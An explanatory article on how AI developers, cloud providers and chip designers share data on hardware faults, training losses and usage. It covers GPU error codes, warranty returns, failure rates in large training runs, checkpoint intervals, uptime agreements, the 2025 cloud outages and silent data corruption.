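# Incident and usage reporting between AI developers and their compute and hardware providers

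## Who holds which data

Incident and usage reporting is the exchange of information between AI developers and their compute and hardware providers about what goes wrong in AI computing, what the failures cost, and what people use the machines and models for. An AI developer is a company that trains frontier models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. Developers rent or buy much of their computing power from other firms, and often sell their models through other firms too. Evidence about a broken chip, a wasted week of training or a criminal's use of a chatbot is therefore spread across several companies, each with its own contracts and reasons for keeping information private. Some of that evidence is shared automatically, some is shared only when an employee decides to send it, and some never leaves the company that recorded it.

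### The supply chain

The supply chain starts with the designer of the accelerator, a chip built for AI computation. Nvidia and AMD sell graphics processing units (GPUs), Google designs tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon designs Trainium chips. A foundry, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, makes the chips. Server makers then mount several of them in a node, the unit that operators usually take out of service when hardware fails. A compute provider runs data centres of these nodes and rents the accelerators to others.

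The AI developer trains its models on these machines, then runs the finished models on them to answer customers' requests. Many requests reach the developer directly, through its own apps or its API (the interface that lets a customer's software call the model). Others come through a deployment platform, a service through which one company offers another's models to customers. The main examples are Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Vertex AI, which SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, lists under its newer name, Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The end customer may be a single programmer or a bank with thousands of staff.

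Companies can hold several positions in this chain. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains its own models and sells Claude, the model of its competitor Anthropic. Google has also invested about $23 billion in Anthropic, and Amazon about $18 billion, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The article covers the filing that Anthropic published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, in which Anthropic describes the big clouds as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". OpenAI may soon be in a similar position. It intends to buy Google's chips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*, though the report relies on one unnamed source and the terms are still open. Meta, by contrast, provides most of its own computing power.

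New arrangements are adding firms to the chain. *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, a UA.News article that draws on Fortune's reporting, describes a series of agreements under which Anthropic uses Nvidia GPUs that SpaceX owns. It also describes a plan named Anthropic Direct, in which outside partners supply the site and electricity and run the data centre day to day, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. Anthropic says it wants to depend less on suppliers that compete with it. One company may therefore record a cooling failure while another records the chip errors it causes.

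### Faults, losses and usage

A fault is a defect or malfunction in hardware or software, whether or not anyone notices it. Most of the evidence for hardware faults is telemetry, the measurements that machines report automatically, such as temperatures, error codes and hours in use. Telemetry can miss faults because a damaged chip can return a wrong result without raising an error, which is called silent data corruption. A loss is the hardware, computing time or money that a firm loses through failure, theft or diversion. (The "training loss" in machine learning is a measure of a model's error.) A usage record is data on how somebody used computing power or a model, ranging from a monthly total on an invoice to the full text of prompts and outputs.

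Data about a single incident can be split among the AI developer, the compute provider and the chip designer. Suppose one accelerator fails during a training run on 10,000 of them, and the run stops for half an hour while engineers swap the node and restart from the last saved state. The compute provider's telemetry contains one error code from one chip. The loss is 5,000 chip-hours of idle time, plus whatever work the run had done since the last save. Only the developer can calculate this loss, because only the developer knows that the other 9,999 chips were waiting. The provider's meters may record the half hour as ordinary use. A chip designer who receives only the error code will conclude that one part broke, without learning that the failure stopped the whole run.

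Firms can also agree not to keep some usage records. Under zero data retention, the company that runs the model does not store prompts and outputs once it has answered a request. It can still count tokens, the small units of text by which many customers are charged, so it can bill for usage without keeping the content. An abuse classifier, an automatic filter that scores prompts and outputs for signs of forbidden use, can still check each request. But if a pattern across many harmless-looking requests comes to light a week later, nobody can go back to the text.

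Zero data retention is common enough that customers expect it. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that OpenAI offers it to eligible customers of its most advanced models. OpenAI is also testing "private inference", which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its technology processes them. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retain records for 30 days for its most capable models. It now lets business customers keep those records in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic cannot read them.

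### What each firm can see

According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of cloud firms as intermediaries in AI regulation, a compute provider has at least billing information and basic technical data on the use of its hardware. From these it could probably tell a large training run from inference (the running of a finished model) and estimate how much computing power a job consumed. The study argues that these methods are feasible, but does not claim that providers already used them routinely. Without access to the customer's code and data, a provider could not establish which data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

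The estimate also covers only one provider's machines. In a filing quoted by Mint, Anthropic tells investors that it manages its computing capacity "as a single, fungible pool from multiple strategic partners", with software that sends work to whichever chips will be most productive. Each supplier can count the hours it supplied but not the whole pool. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development and, by estimate, less than a third to serving customers, a split that no supplier could have worked out from its own meters.

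The developer also lacks some data. It may know little about the history of a node it rents, and it can't see how its model is used when another company sells it. According to the AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business) documentation page *Data protection*, Amazon copies the developer's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates. The developer has no access to those accounts, so it can't see the logs or customers' prompts and completions on Bedrock.

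The table shows who usually holds each kind of data. Individual contracts can change this, especially for developers that rent whole machines and can read the error codes themselves.

| Information | Who sees it directly | Who learns of it only if told | Who can tell them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip error codes | Compute provider; the AI developer if its lease gives access to the machine | Chip designer, server maker | Compute provider or AI developer |
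| A corrupted training run | AI developer | Compute provider, chip designer | AI developer |
| A design or manufacturing defect common to many chips | Chip designer, once enough reports have arrived | Compute providers, AI developers | Chip designer |
| Total chip-hours | Compute provider, for its own machines; AI developer, for everything it uses | Chip designer, governments, investors | Compute provider or AI developer |
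| What the chip-hours were for | AI developer | Compute provider (which can estimate), investors, governments | AI developer |
| Prompts sent through the developer's own API | Customer, AI developer | Compute provider | AI developer or customer |
| Prompts sent through a cloud platform | Customer; the platform, within the limits of its own rules | AI developer | Platform or customer |
| Sales through a cloud platform | Platform | AI developer | Platform |

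Information in the last row is shared reliably because both sides need it for payment. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. No comparable payment depends on a fault report or a suspicious prompt. The Hindustan Times reports that sales through cloud companies brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, in the same newspaper, gives half-year revenue as $16.3 billion, so roughly $7.8 billion reached Anthropic through these companies.

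### Why a firm may keep what it knows to itself

Customer confidentiality is the reason firms give most readily for not sharing data, and it is a valid one. A law firm that sends client documents to a model wants as few people as possible to read them, and may have a duty to its clients to ensure this. Companies also compete on confidentiality. Metz reports that when Anthropic announced its retention policy, it conceded that the change would be unpopular with customers used to zero retention and would endanger its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

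Liability is a less visible reason for both sides to withhold information. If a compute provider confirms in writing that a batch of nodes gave wrong results, its customer has the basis for a claim. A developer that admits its own code caused the problem gives up that claim. Their caution is understandable given the sums involved. Anthropic has committed at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033 and $110 billion to Amazon through 2036, and owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Contract terms that the parties seldom publish determine who pays for hours lost to a faulty chip, and neither side gains by accepting responsibility early.

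Even friendly firms would have commercial reasons to withhold data from each other. A useful report on a failed training run may reveal the model's size, the software that spreads it across chips and when the run is due to finish. If the supplier also trains models, that report goes to a rival. Anthropic warns in its filing that cloud providers already have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" and could favour their own models. Chip designers have a similar worry about failure rates, which any buyer able to move its work elsewhere could use to bargain. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst quoted by Mint, says that a customer with four chip platforms to choose from negotiates very differently from one without that choice.

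Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and stand to lose money if its training runs fail, so they have a reason to help repair faults quickly. Their stakes give them much less reason to tell anyone else about those faults, such as another buyer of the same chip.

Storing data and investigating incidents also cost money. Storage may be the smaller expense. Anthropic expects customers' fees for holding 30 days of prompts to be "immaterial" beside their other cloud storage fees, though that is the company's own forecast about a new product. Investigations probably cost more, because testing an accelerator takes it away from paid work, and a fault that could lie in the chip, the compiler (the software that translates a program into the chip's instructions) or the developer's code takes engineers from more than one company to trace.

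### The split of security duties

Cloud contracts explicitly divide security duties. Under what AWS calls its shared responsibility model, AWS protects the infrastructure that runs its cloud, while the customer controls the content it stores there and manages security settings. AWS is therefore responsible if an intruder breaks into the data centre, and the customer is responsible if an intruder logs in with the customer's stolen password. AWS advises customers to require a second proof of identity at login and to set up their own logging of user activity. Without those logs, a customer may have little to show an investigator after a break-in.

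This division of protective duties suits two parties, but AI services often involve three or more. When Anthropic rents accelerators from AWS, Anthropic is the customer, and it is fairly clear who is responsible for what. When a bank buys Claude through Bedrock, the bank is the customer and AWS operates the model. Anthropic, which built the model and knows best how people abuse it, is not included in the division. The division also doesn't settle who must notify whom when protection fails, so the firms rely on other clauses and the law for that.

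### One model on many machines

In 2025, for example, Anthropic served Claude on Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs, and sold it through its own API, Bedrock and Vertex AI. By April 2026 it was also selling Claude on Microsoft Foundry (Anthropic, 2026). That month it announced a second route inside Amazon's cloud, Claude Platform on AWS, with the same account and billing. By October it counted AMD among its chip suppliers. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that customer verification varies by access channel, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

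Suppose that users of Bedrock and users of Anthropic's API both start to complain of garbled answers. Anthropic knows which code it changed last week, but it cannot read the Bedrock prompts or any log of those requests. AWS cannot see the complaints arriving at the API. The chip designer's engineers understand the quirks of their own compiler, but they will probably hear of the problem only when someone brings them an example they can reproduce. The users can see the garbled text but don't know which chip produced it. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a similar case at Anthropic in August and September 2025, when three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates.

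No company in that chain had the complete record. Assembling it would have required several of them to share data that they had contractual or commercial reasons to withhold. Which of these information flows work, which fail, and what are the consequences of the failures?

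## Faults that stop a training run or a service

A failed accelerator that stops a training run is hard to miss, and chip designers, server makers and clouds all have routines for dealing with one. The developer usually gets a working machine back, but information about why the old one failed and what the failure cost is shared much less widely.

### From error code to warranty return

When an Nvidia GPU stops responding in the middle of a run, Nvidia's driver, the software that connects the chip to the operating system, writes a line in the machine's log with a number called an Xid code. Xid 79, with the message "GPU has fallen off the bus", means that the server can no longer reach the chip. Other codes indicate memory errors or faults in NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs in a server.

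Whoever runs the operating system sees this line first, and on a rented virtual machine (a software-defined computer running on the cloud provider's hardware) that is the customer. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot GPU VMs* directs customers to their own Linux system's log, so an AI developer may know the code before anyone at the cloud provider does.

The code narrows down the cause but may not identify it. Nvidia's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* advises customers to keep the whole message, with the time, GPU model and driver version, and to look for other codes beside it, because the right response can depend on the combination. The catalogue lists actions for tenants (the companies that rent the machine), such as restarting the application, resetting the GPU or contacting support. Some actions need access that only the provider has. The broken part may also be outside the GPU.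 According to Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support article for one of its AI servers, codes 74 and 79 often result from errors in the retimers, small chips that refresh the signal on its way to the GPU. Dell published the diagnosis with a fix, so any operator of that server can find it.

To check the node's health, the operator next drains it, giving it no new work and letting existing jobs finish, and then runs Nvidia's standard diagnostic program. The thorough version takes about 30 minutes, according to Nvidia's *GPU Node Triage*.

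When something fails in a large run, someone first has to find the faulty node. The GPUs exchange results at every step, so one failure can leave thousands of them hanging. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a tool Meta uses to find the fault. Every 5 to 20 seconds, it collects records from the software through which the GPUs communicate and works out which GPU is holding up the rest. In test jobs with about 1,500 injected failures, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. The records come from the training software, so a cloud provider that only rents out the machines would not have them unless the customer sent them.

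The developer then has to get the node out of its cluster. Google Cloud's *Report faulty host* describes a command that lets customers on the newer GPU machine types report a node themselves and track its repair. They must give a reason, according to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot report faulty host API errors*, and Google limits how often they can send reports. One listed reason is an unrecoverable GPU error, and the customer can add the Xid code. Nvidia's *Breakfix Requirements* requires the company's cloud partners to offer a similar interface that lets tenants hand back a node or a whole rack for maintenance and ask for a replacement. The process is more manual at Huawei Cloud, where *What Can I Do If an Xid Error Is Displayed* tells customers to search the log for the code, move their service to another machine, collect the fault data and contact support.

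The developer gives the cloud provider a fairly precise report and gets back a repair status and a working machine. The developer can't tell from these whether the cause was a loose cable or a defect in a part used in all its other servers.

After this the developer usually has no role, because the provider owns the hardware. Nvidia's *Working with Xid Errors* says to report suspected hardware faults to the hardware vendor and only driver faults to Nvidia. The ticket to the vendor should include the logs and a list of the steps already taken. If a customer's application was involved, Nvidia also asks for its details and, where possible, links to its source code. A cloud provider can supply the logs but would need to get the code from the developer, which has strong commercial reasons to refuse.

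Whether the GPU qualifies for a warranty return depends on a deeper test, the field diagnostic. GPU memory contains spare rows, and the chip can swap a bad row for a spare one. Under Nvidia's *RMA Policy*, a GPU with a memory fault qualifies once this repair fails and the field diagnostic confirms the failure. The repair fails, for example, when a memory bank that has already used eight spare rows for uncorrectable errors has another such error, or when an uncorrectable error occurs after 512 swaps on the whole GPU. A memory error can therefore crash a job without making the GPU eligible for return.

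Under Nvidia's 2023 guide *RMA Process*, the company refuses returns for failures that occur only with memory error correction switched off. *HW Field Diag*, also from 2023, describes a diagnostic program that shows the operator "PASS", "FAIL" or "RETEST" and writes a binary log that Nvidia's engineers use for the diagnosis. Large customers may well get an explanation through their contacts at Nvidia, but a tenant two contracts away from Nvidia has no direct claim to one.

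### What the chip designer learns

The number of returned boards is a poor measure of how often chips fail. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied Delta, a University of Illinois system with 448 A100 GPUs and 608 of the newer H100s. In 11.7 million GPU-hours, the logs recorded 16,642 critical errors, but the operators replaced only six GPUs. About 10,600 of the errors were of a type that a user's faulty program can cause, which still leaves about 6,000 others.

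Nvidia now gets fault data more directly through Fleet Intelligence, a service it offers free to owners, operators and cloud tenants. A small monitoring program on each node sends temperatures, power use and error codes to Nvidia's cloud, and the customer gets alerts and advice on repairs. Nvidia gathers anonymous fault signals from all the enrolled machines and plans to use them to predict failures. The combined data could reveal a defect that no single company would recognise, such as one that appears once or twice at each of fifty companies.

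The service is optional, as Nvidia stressed when it first announced the software, so the value of the pooled data depends on how many operators join. Nvidia also says the program collects only machine data, so the data do not show how much the developer lost from a failure.

Developers have some reason to be careful about adding a monitoring program to every node. In December 2024, almost all of OpenAI's services went down for four hours. In its written account of the failure, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison on his blog, OpenAI blamed a new telemetry service that overloaded the software managing its clusters. Nvidia has tried to address such concerns by publishing its monitoring program's source code and preventing the program from changing a machine's settings.

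Error codes also miss many failures. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers the training of a 102-billion-parameter model on 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs in late 2025. Of 21 failures, Xid codes located only 10. Three were GPU hardware failures without a code, four were slowdowns, and four remained unexplained. One GPU swapped out 254 rows of memory over 55 days, after errors that the hardware had corrected itself and that Nvidia tells operators they can ignore. No Xid code appeared before the server stopped recognising the GPU and the operators replaced it. One case proves little, but Nvidia could look for the same pattern in thousands of other GPUs if it had their data.

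Five organisations ran that cluster together: SK Telecom operated the cloud, Upstage developed the model, Lablup supplied the management software, Nvidia the hardware and VAST Data the storage. They fed their measurements into one monitoring system, which helped them find out why training was taking more than eight hours to start instead of minutes. The application logs showed only a delay, and the storage measurements did not reveal the access pattern behind it. With all the data on one timeline, the teams found that reads that should have been large and orderly were reaching the storage as many small, random ones. They cut the start time to under eight minutes. Each slow start had wasted about 3,800 GPU-hours across the run's 480 GPUs.

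Lablup concludes that no single team could have found the cause. That is plausible, but Lablup sells software for this purpose, and nobody tested whether one team could have done it. The five partners also shared a project and did not compete with each other, which made sharing information much easier than it would be between Anthropic and Google.

### Failure rates in the field

Some of the most detailed figures for very large runs come from Meta, which trains on its own machines. During the 54-day training of Llama 3 in 2024, on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every 186 minutes on average. Salpekar and colleagues give newer figures for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Hardware caused 78% of them. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory next to the processor, was the largest single cause,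 at 22.9%. Software bugs accounted for 7.1%, and numerical errors, including silent data corruption, for 5.5%. The job still spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training.

The causes of interruptions change quickly, so a developer that planned its spare parts from Meta's earlier list would have stocked the wrong ones. Faulty GPU computation was once Meta's main problem but fell to fourth after engineers dealt with specific failures and isolated malfunctioning GPUs. Problems with devices on the server's internal connections went from negligible to 18% of interruptions. A bug in the storage drives' built-in software that locked the drives into read-only mode also contributed to failures in the newer system.

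Meta's table of unexpected interruptions also lists 42 cases of host maintenance, even though Meta owned both the training job and the machines. Cloud providers generally warn customers before planned maintenance, but a warning helps only if the training software can act on it in time, for example by saving its progress and moving to another node.

The same paper gives a rate of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. Each restart takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time. To reduce this loss, Meta splits the run into several groups of GPUs that each hold a full copy of the model, so a GPU failure stops only its own group. This reduced the stall after each failure to about 3 minutes and raised useful training time to 80%.

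The 18-minute figure shows how hard it is to apply one system's failure rate to another. If each server holds eight GPUs, the rate from the 32,000-GPU job would mean a failure every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. The paper's figure implies a rate nearly three times as high, and the paper describes that figure as an estimate in one place and as production data in another. A cloud customer, without access to either system's logs, could not tell which rate to plan for.

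Results for different chip generations are just as easy to misread. On Delta, each H100 had an uncorrectable memory error about once in 88,800 hours, 3.2 times as often as an A100, which had one about every 283,300 hours. Most of the difference comes from memory size, since these H100s have 96 gigabytes and the A100s only 40. Both rates also rest on few errors, 24 on the H100s and 34 on the A100s. The H100s did far better on other parts, with three errors in an onboard control processor and none in NVLink, against 3,857 and 1,922 on the A100s. However, Cui and colleagues observed the H100s for only 146 days, and in a version that Nvidia packages with its own main processor. Most Delta jobs ran on a single GPU, so the results may not hold for a frontier training run.

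The Delta study also found that Nvidia's developer manual did not highlight failures of communication with the A100's power-management unit, although these led to a failed job 98% of the time. AWS had meanwhile passed on a lesson from running many machines, advising its customers to switch off the troublesome control processor and accept slower performance.

Faults that spread between layers of a system take longer to resolve. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 72,550 repair tickets from four years of operating one AI platform, which it divides into four layers: hardware, its built-in software, the programs that diagnose faults, and the programs that assign work and repairs. Nearly half the tickets (49%) involved faults that spread from one layer to another. Tickets that spanned all four layers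 took 36.5 days on average to resolve, compared with 5.5 days for those confined to one layer. Harder faults probably spread more, so the boundaries between layers may not cause the whole delay. One operator owned all four layers. When two or three companies own them, each handover also needs a support ticket and perhaps a lawyer's approval.

That study doesn't name the operator, but three of its four authors work at Meta. Most published failure data comes from universities and from companies that own their machines, such as Meta and ByteDance. Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have published a comparable breakdown for any of their training runs, and cloud providers don't normally publish failure rates by chip model.

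### What a wrong failure rate costs

Developers protect a training run against failures by saving checkpoints, complete copies of the run's state from which it can restart. After a failure, all work since the last checkpoint is lost. Saving more often reduces that loss, but each save takes time.

Let C be the time that a save takes, M the average time between failures, and T the interval between saves. Saving uses up a share C/T of the run. A failure strikes on average halfway through an interval and destroys T/2 of work, and this happens once every M, so failures cost a share T/(2M). The total loss, leaving out the time for restarts, is about

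C/T + T/(2M).

The loss is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the Young/Daly formula, T = √(2CM). It assumes that failures arrive at random at a steady rate and that saves are short compared with the time between failures.

Suppose a save takes 2 minutes and failures come every 186 minutes, as they did for Llama 3. Saving every 27 minutes is best, and the run then loses about 15% of its time. A developer who wrongly believes that failures come once a day will save every 76 minutes and lose 23%. The table also shows this calculation for a save of 18 seconds, the time that Lablup estimated for the main phase of its run.

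| Time to save | Failure interval the developer assumes | Time between saves | Time lost at the true interval of 186 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 186 minutes | 27 minutes | 15% |
| 2 minutes | 24 hours | 76 minutes | 23% |
| 18 seconds | 186 minutes | 11 minutes | 6% |
| 18 seconds | 24 hours | 29 minutes | 9% |

On 16,384 GPUs over 54 days, the mistake with 2-minute saves would waste about 1.8 million GPU-hours, or $3.6 million at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour.

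Smaller mistakes matter much less, because the formula takes a square root. A developer that is wrong about M by a factor of two, in either direction, increases its loss by only about 6%, from 14.7% to 15.6% of the run. It can also correct the mistake quickly. At one failure every 186 minutes, it would see seven or eight failures on the first day and could then change the interval. The supplier's figures matter most before the run begins, when the developer decides how many spare nodes to rent and how fast its storage needs to be.

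Operators don't always choose the best checkpoint interval, even with good data. In its main phase, the Lablup cluster saved every 133.5 minutes, although the best interval was about 45 minutes given its measured failure interval of 56.2 hours. Because failures were rare, the loss was only 2.2%, compared with about 1.3% at the best interval. These figures exclude restarts, which took an average of 33 minutes to load the saved state and the data, regardless of the checkpoint interval.

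### Uptime and useful work

A service-level agreement is the part of a cloud contract in which the provider promises a minimum level of service, usually stated as the share of each month during which the customer can reach a machine or an API. If the provider misses the target, the customer normally gets a credit, which is a percentage off the bill for the affected service. Large developers negotiate their own terms.

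Credits depend on what the customer paid for the failed machine, which accounts for only a small part of the loss. Suppose one eight-GPU server fails during a run on 100,000 GPUs and is out of service for 19 hours, as a node on Delta was after a memory error. The server loses 152 GPU-hours. If the run stops for 10 minutes to restart, the whole cluster loses almost 16,700 GPU-hours. A full refund for the server would cover less than 1% of the total.

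Uptime figures don't show this because they average over machines. If a server failed every 18 minutes in such a run, each of its 12,500 servers would fail about once every 156 days. With 19-hour repairs, the average server would be available 99.5% of the time. But under Meta's older restart method, the run would make progress only 44% of the time. The provider would meet a 99% uptime commitment even though the customer lost more than half of the computing time it paid for.

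Spare nodes can make up for some of the downtime. Nodes on Delta were available 99.3% to 99.4% of the time, or down about 10 minutes a day each. Cui and colleagues projected that a large job would need 5% extra nodes to stay available 99.9% of the time, at a cost of more than $1 million a month in their example. If each node were available 99.9% of the time, the job would need only 2% extra. Agreements usually specify the credit more clearly than they specify which company pays for the spares.

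Slow nodes are an even bigger problem for anyone who relies on uptime, because they never go down. Operators of the Lablup cluster noticed that certain nodes slowed training, so they kept them out of large runs by giving them separate small jobs. Three of the 63 nodes accounted for over half of all exclusions. An ordinary usage record would show those nodes as healthy and busy. One study that Lablup cites found slow components in 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs, which finished 35% later on average. Another study attributed most slowdowns to how developers divide up the work, not to the hardware. A provider could fairly refuse to pay credits for slowdowns that developers cause in this way.

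Replacement hardware can also be running but unusable for training. After engineers replaced hardware in the Lablup cluster, nobody renewed the GPU software licences, so the new machines could not join the pool. The run needed 60 nodes to start, and automatic restarts failed for hours. The partners later moved to a licence that isn't tied to a particular machine. Tracking useful training time would have revealed the problem immediately, but only the developer can measure that time, and a supplier would have to trust the developer's figures before paying out on them.

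### When the cloud or the network fails

Customers can lose access to an AI service even when every accelerator behind it is working. Ordinary cloud or network software caused three large failures in 2025. Willison has collected extracts from the suppliers' post-mortems.

Google Cloud's failure began on 12 June, two weeks after engineers added code for checking customers' quotas. The code never ran during the rollout because only a particular policy change would trigger it. When that change arrived with blank fields, Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the checking software crashed in every region. Spreading machines across several Google regions would have given a customer little protection.

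AWS had a different problem in its Northern Virginia region in October. To make the system safer, it had installed more than one copy of the program that updates the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other services depend. Two copies were making updates at the same time. The slower copy overwrote a new address plan with an old one, and the faster copy then deleted the old plan as out of date. This removed every address for DynamoDB, and the disruption lasted 14.5 hours.

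The Cloudflare failure of 18 November was the most visible to AI users. Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors, and people could not reach ChatGPT and Claude, among other services. According to Cloudflare, a change to database permissions produced duplicate entries in a file that its software uses to detect bots. The file doubled in size and went out to every machine in the network. It exceeded the software's fixed size limit, so the software crashed and visitors received error messages.

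Cloudflare published a detailed sequence of events, including the error message. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published similarly detailed accounts of how the failure affected their services. OpenAI did publish one about its telemetry failure in 2024, as did Anthropic about its three bugs in 2025, but those faults were their own. When a supplier is at fault, a developer can refer customers to the supplier's explanation and has little to gain from listing its own losses. An outsider can therefore find out which Cloudflare file grew too large, but not how many ChatGPT requests failed or whether OpenAI could have rerouted them.

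A developer choosing its suppliers can still use the technical accounts to see which protections would have worked. Running a model on several clouds, as Anthropic does, can help when one of them fails, as Google's or Amazon's did. It helps much less when the failure is at a network company that users go through to reach all of them.

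## Faults that give wrong results without an error message

A chip that silently corrupts data keeps running and logs no Xid error code that anyone could report. GPU memory is fairly well protected because it stores extra bits that let the chip detect and repair small errors. The circuits that do the arithmetic mostly have no such check. If one of them multiplies two numbers incorrectly, the memory stores the wrong product without flagging an error.

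*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 GPUs that gave wrong results without an error message at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Error registers, performance counters, clock speeds and temperatures looked the same on the defective GPUs as on healthy ones. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence would therefore probably have shown nothing unusual. The chip vendor's analysis suggested that long, intensive use had gradually changed the electrical resistance of the circuits until some calculations came out wrong.

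### Tests between customers

The compute provider is in the best position to test the hardware. According to Meta (2022), a new server has usually had only a few hours of testing at the vendor and at most a couple of days at the company that assembled it. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes how one cloud provider runs stress tests on each newly installed node, then trains a small language model on it and compares the outputs with stored correct answers. The provider repeats the tests whenever a customer returns the node.

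The cloud provider can't run these tests while a customer is using the node, and a large training run may occupy it for months. Many faults develop in that time. At ByteDance, testing before deployment caught only 25% of the defects that Zheng and colleagues tracked. Another 25% appeared within two months, 10% within six months, and 40% around a year after deployment.

Even when a node is free for testing, it may pass its tests and still be faulty. Standard synthetic tests missed more than 60% of ByteDance's defective GPUs, because many faults appear only with a particular operation, number format or range of input values. Faults may also appear only rarely. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 50 times with identical settings on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. They also ran the vendor's diagnostics for hours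 on eight faulty machines and detected faults in two. These were hard cases, since all eight machines had passed ByteDance's stress tests before entering service. An earlier study put the diagnostics' success rate at about 70%.

Another of ByteDance's GPUs passed every offline test after a reboot, but the corruption came back a month later. A provider that restarts a suspect node, tests it and rents it out again could therefore pass the fault on to its next customer.

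The AI developer runs the workload that triggers the fault but sees only symptoms that look like its own mistakes. In one case at ByteDance, a GPU corrupted a count of how much data to send to each part of a model, and the program crashed later at a correct line of code. In another case, engineers restarted training ten times from the same checkpoint. The training loss jumped in only some of the runs, at a different step each time, which a software bug would rarely cause. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers often spend days or weeks looking for software bugs before they consider the hardware. A developer that rents its machines might suspect the hardware sooner if it knew that one of its nodes had failed a test the year before.

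### The Harvard and Amazon study

Ma and colleagues measured how such machines affect the training of a language model. They obtained 15 nodes that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption, and paired each with a healthy node. Both nodes in a pair trained the same model on the same data at the same time.

This comparison works only if two healthy machines give identical answers, which they normally don't. Computers round off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The researchers used the XLA compiler to fix the order of the instructions. They then confirmed that all 15 healthy nodes gave identical results, so any difference within a pair had to come from faulty hardware.

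They compared the nodes at three levels:

- **Single blocks of the model.** They checked the output of every attention and feed-forward block, the two main components of each layer. They then overwrote the faulty node's values with the healthy node's, so that errors could not build up.
- **One training step.** They compared the gradients, the numbers that determine how training adjusts each of the model's weights. After each step they copied the healthy node's weights to the faulty one.
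- **A whole period of training.** They let the errors accumulate and compared the resulting models.

Error rates varied widely between nodes. In the block-level test, three nodes made no errors. On Node 11, an average of 2.9% of the values from the attention blocks were wrong in the forward pass, when the model computes its predictions. On Node 14, the average was about 6 in 100 billion. Errors tended to come in bursts, and some were huge. At one point, the wrong values on Node 9 were off by an average factor of almost 10 trillion.

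The effect on the gradients was much smaller. If g is the healthy node's gradient and g′ the faulty node's, the noise-to-signal ratio is

‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖,

the size of the error divided by the size of the correct gradient. The worst ratio in any step on any node was 0.051, on Node 11. Most of the other nodes stayed below 0.02.

In the third test, the researchers trained a model of about 8 billion parameters from scratch for 2,500 steps. The training loss on every faulty node was almost identical to the loss on its healthy partner, but the weights drifted apart. Node 13 matched its partner exactly for 450 steps before drifting. Most nodes drifted at similar speeds although their error rates were very different. Ma and colleagues conclude that a hardware error changes the course of training, and that training itself then widens the gap between the weights.

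A model whose training diverges from a healthy node's is not necessarily worse. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions, and most faulty nodes produced models about as accurate as the healthy node's. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than if the training data had been reordered. On some nodes, however, the training loss suddenly jumped. It usually settled again, but on Node 6 a jump came near the end of training on one question set, and the finished model scored zero, compared with about 91% for the healthy node's model.

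| Node | Wrong values in attention blocks, forward pass | Worst gradient noise-to-signal ratio | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.9% | 0.051 | Weights drifted; loss in training from scratch almost unchanged |
| 10 | 0.48% | 0.010 | Loss matched the healthy node's, even in fine-tuning |
| 6 | About 2 in a billion | 0.004 | One fine-tuned model scored zero |
| 13 | None | 0.004 | No drift in the weights for 450 steps |

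A node's error rate therefore did not reliably indicate how much damage the node did. This makes it hard for a provider to decide which faults are mild enough to ignore, and for a developer to prove a loss from test results alone.

The study covers only 15 nodes, each training a model alone, while a frontier run combines thousands. The training from scratch was short and showed none of the loss jumps that occur in long runs. The error rates for single blocks are probably too low, because the extra checks slow the chips down and the faults seem to depend on how hard the chips are working. Node 14, for example, rarely made errors when the researchers compared every block, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they compared only once per step.

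Outside researchers could hardly have done this work without the provider. Faulty nodes are rare, only the provider's tests identify them, and the provider withdraws them from service as soon as it finds them. The provider set these 15 aside for the study, then repaired them and returned them to service. Ma was at Harvard, and his three co-authors worked at Amazon.

Test records from before and after training also showed that some of the nodes had been healthy at first and began to fail only after customers or staff had used them in training. A developer whose run had included one of those nodes would want to know when the node last passed a test, to decide which checkpoints to trust.

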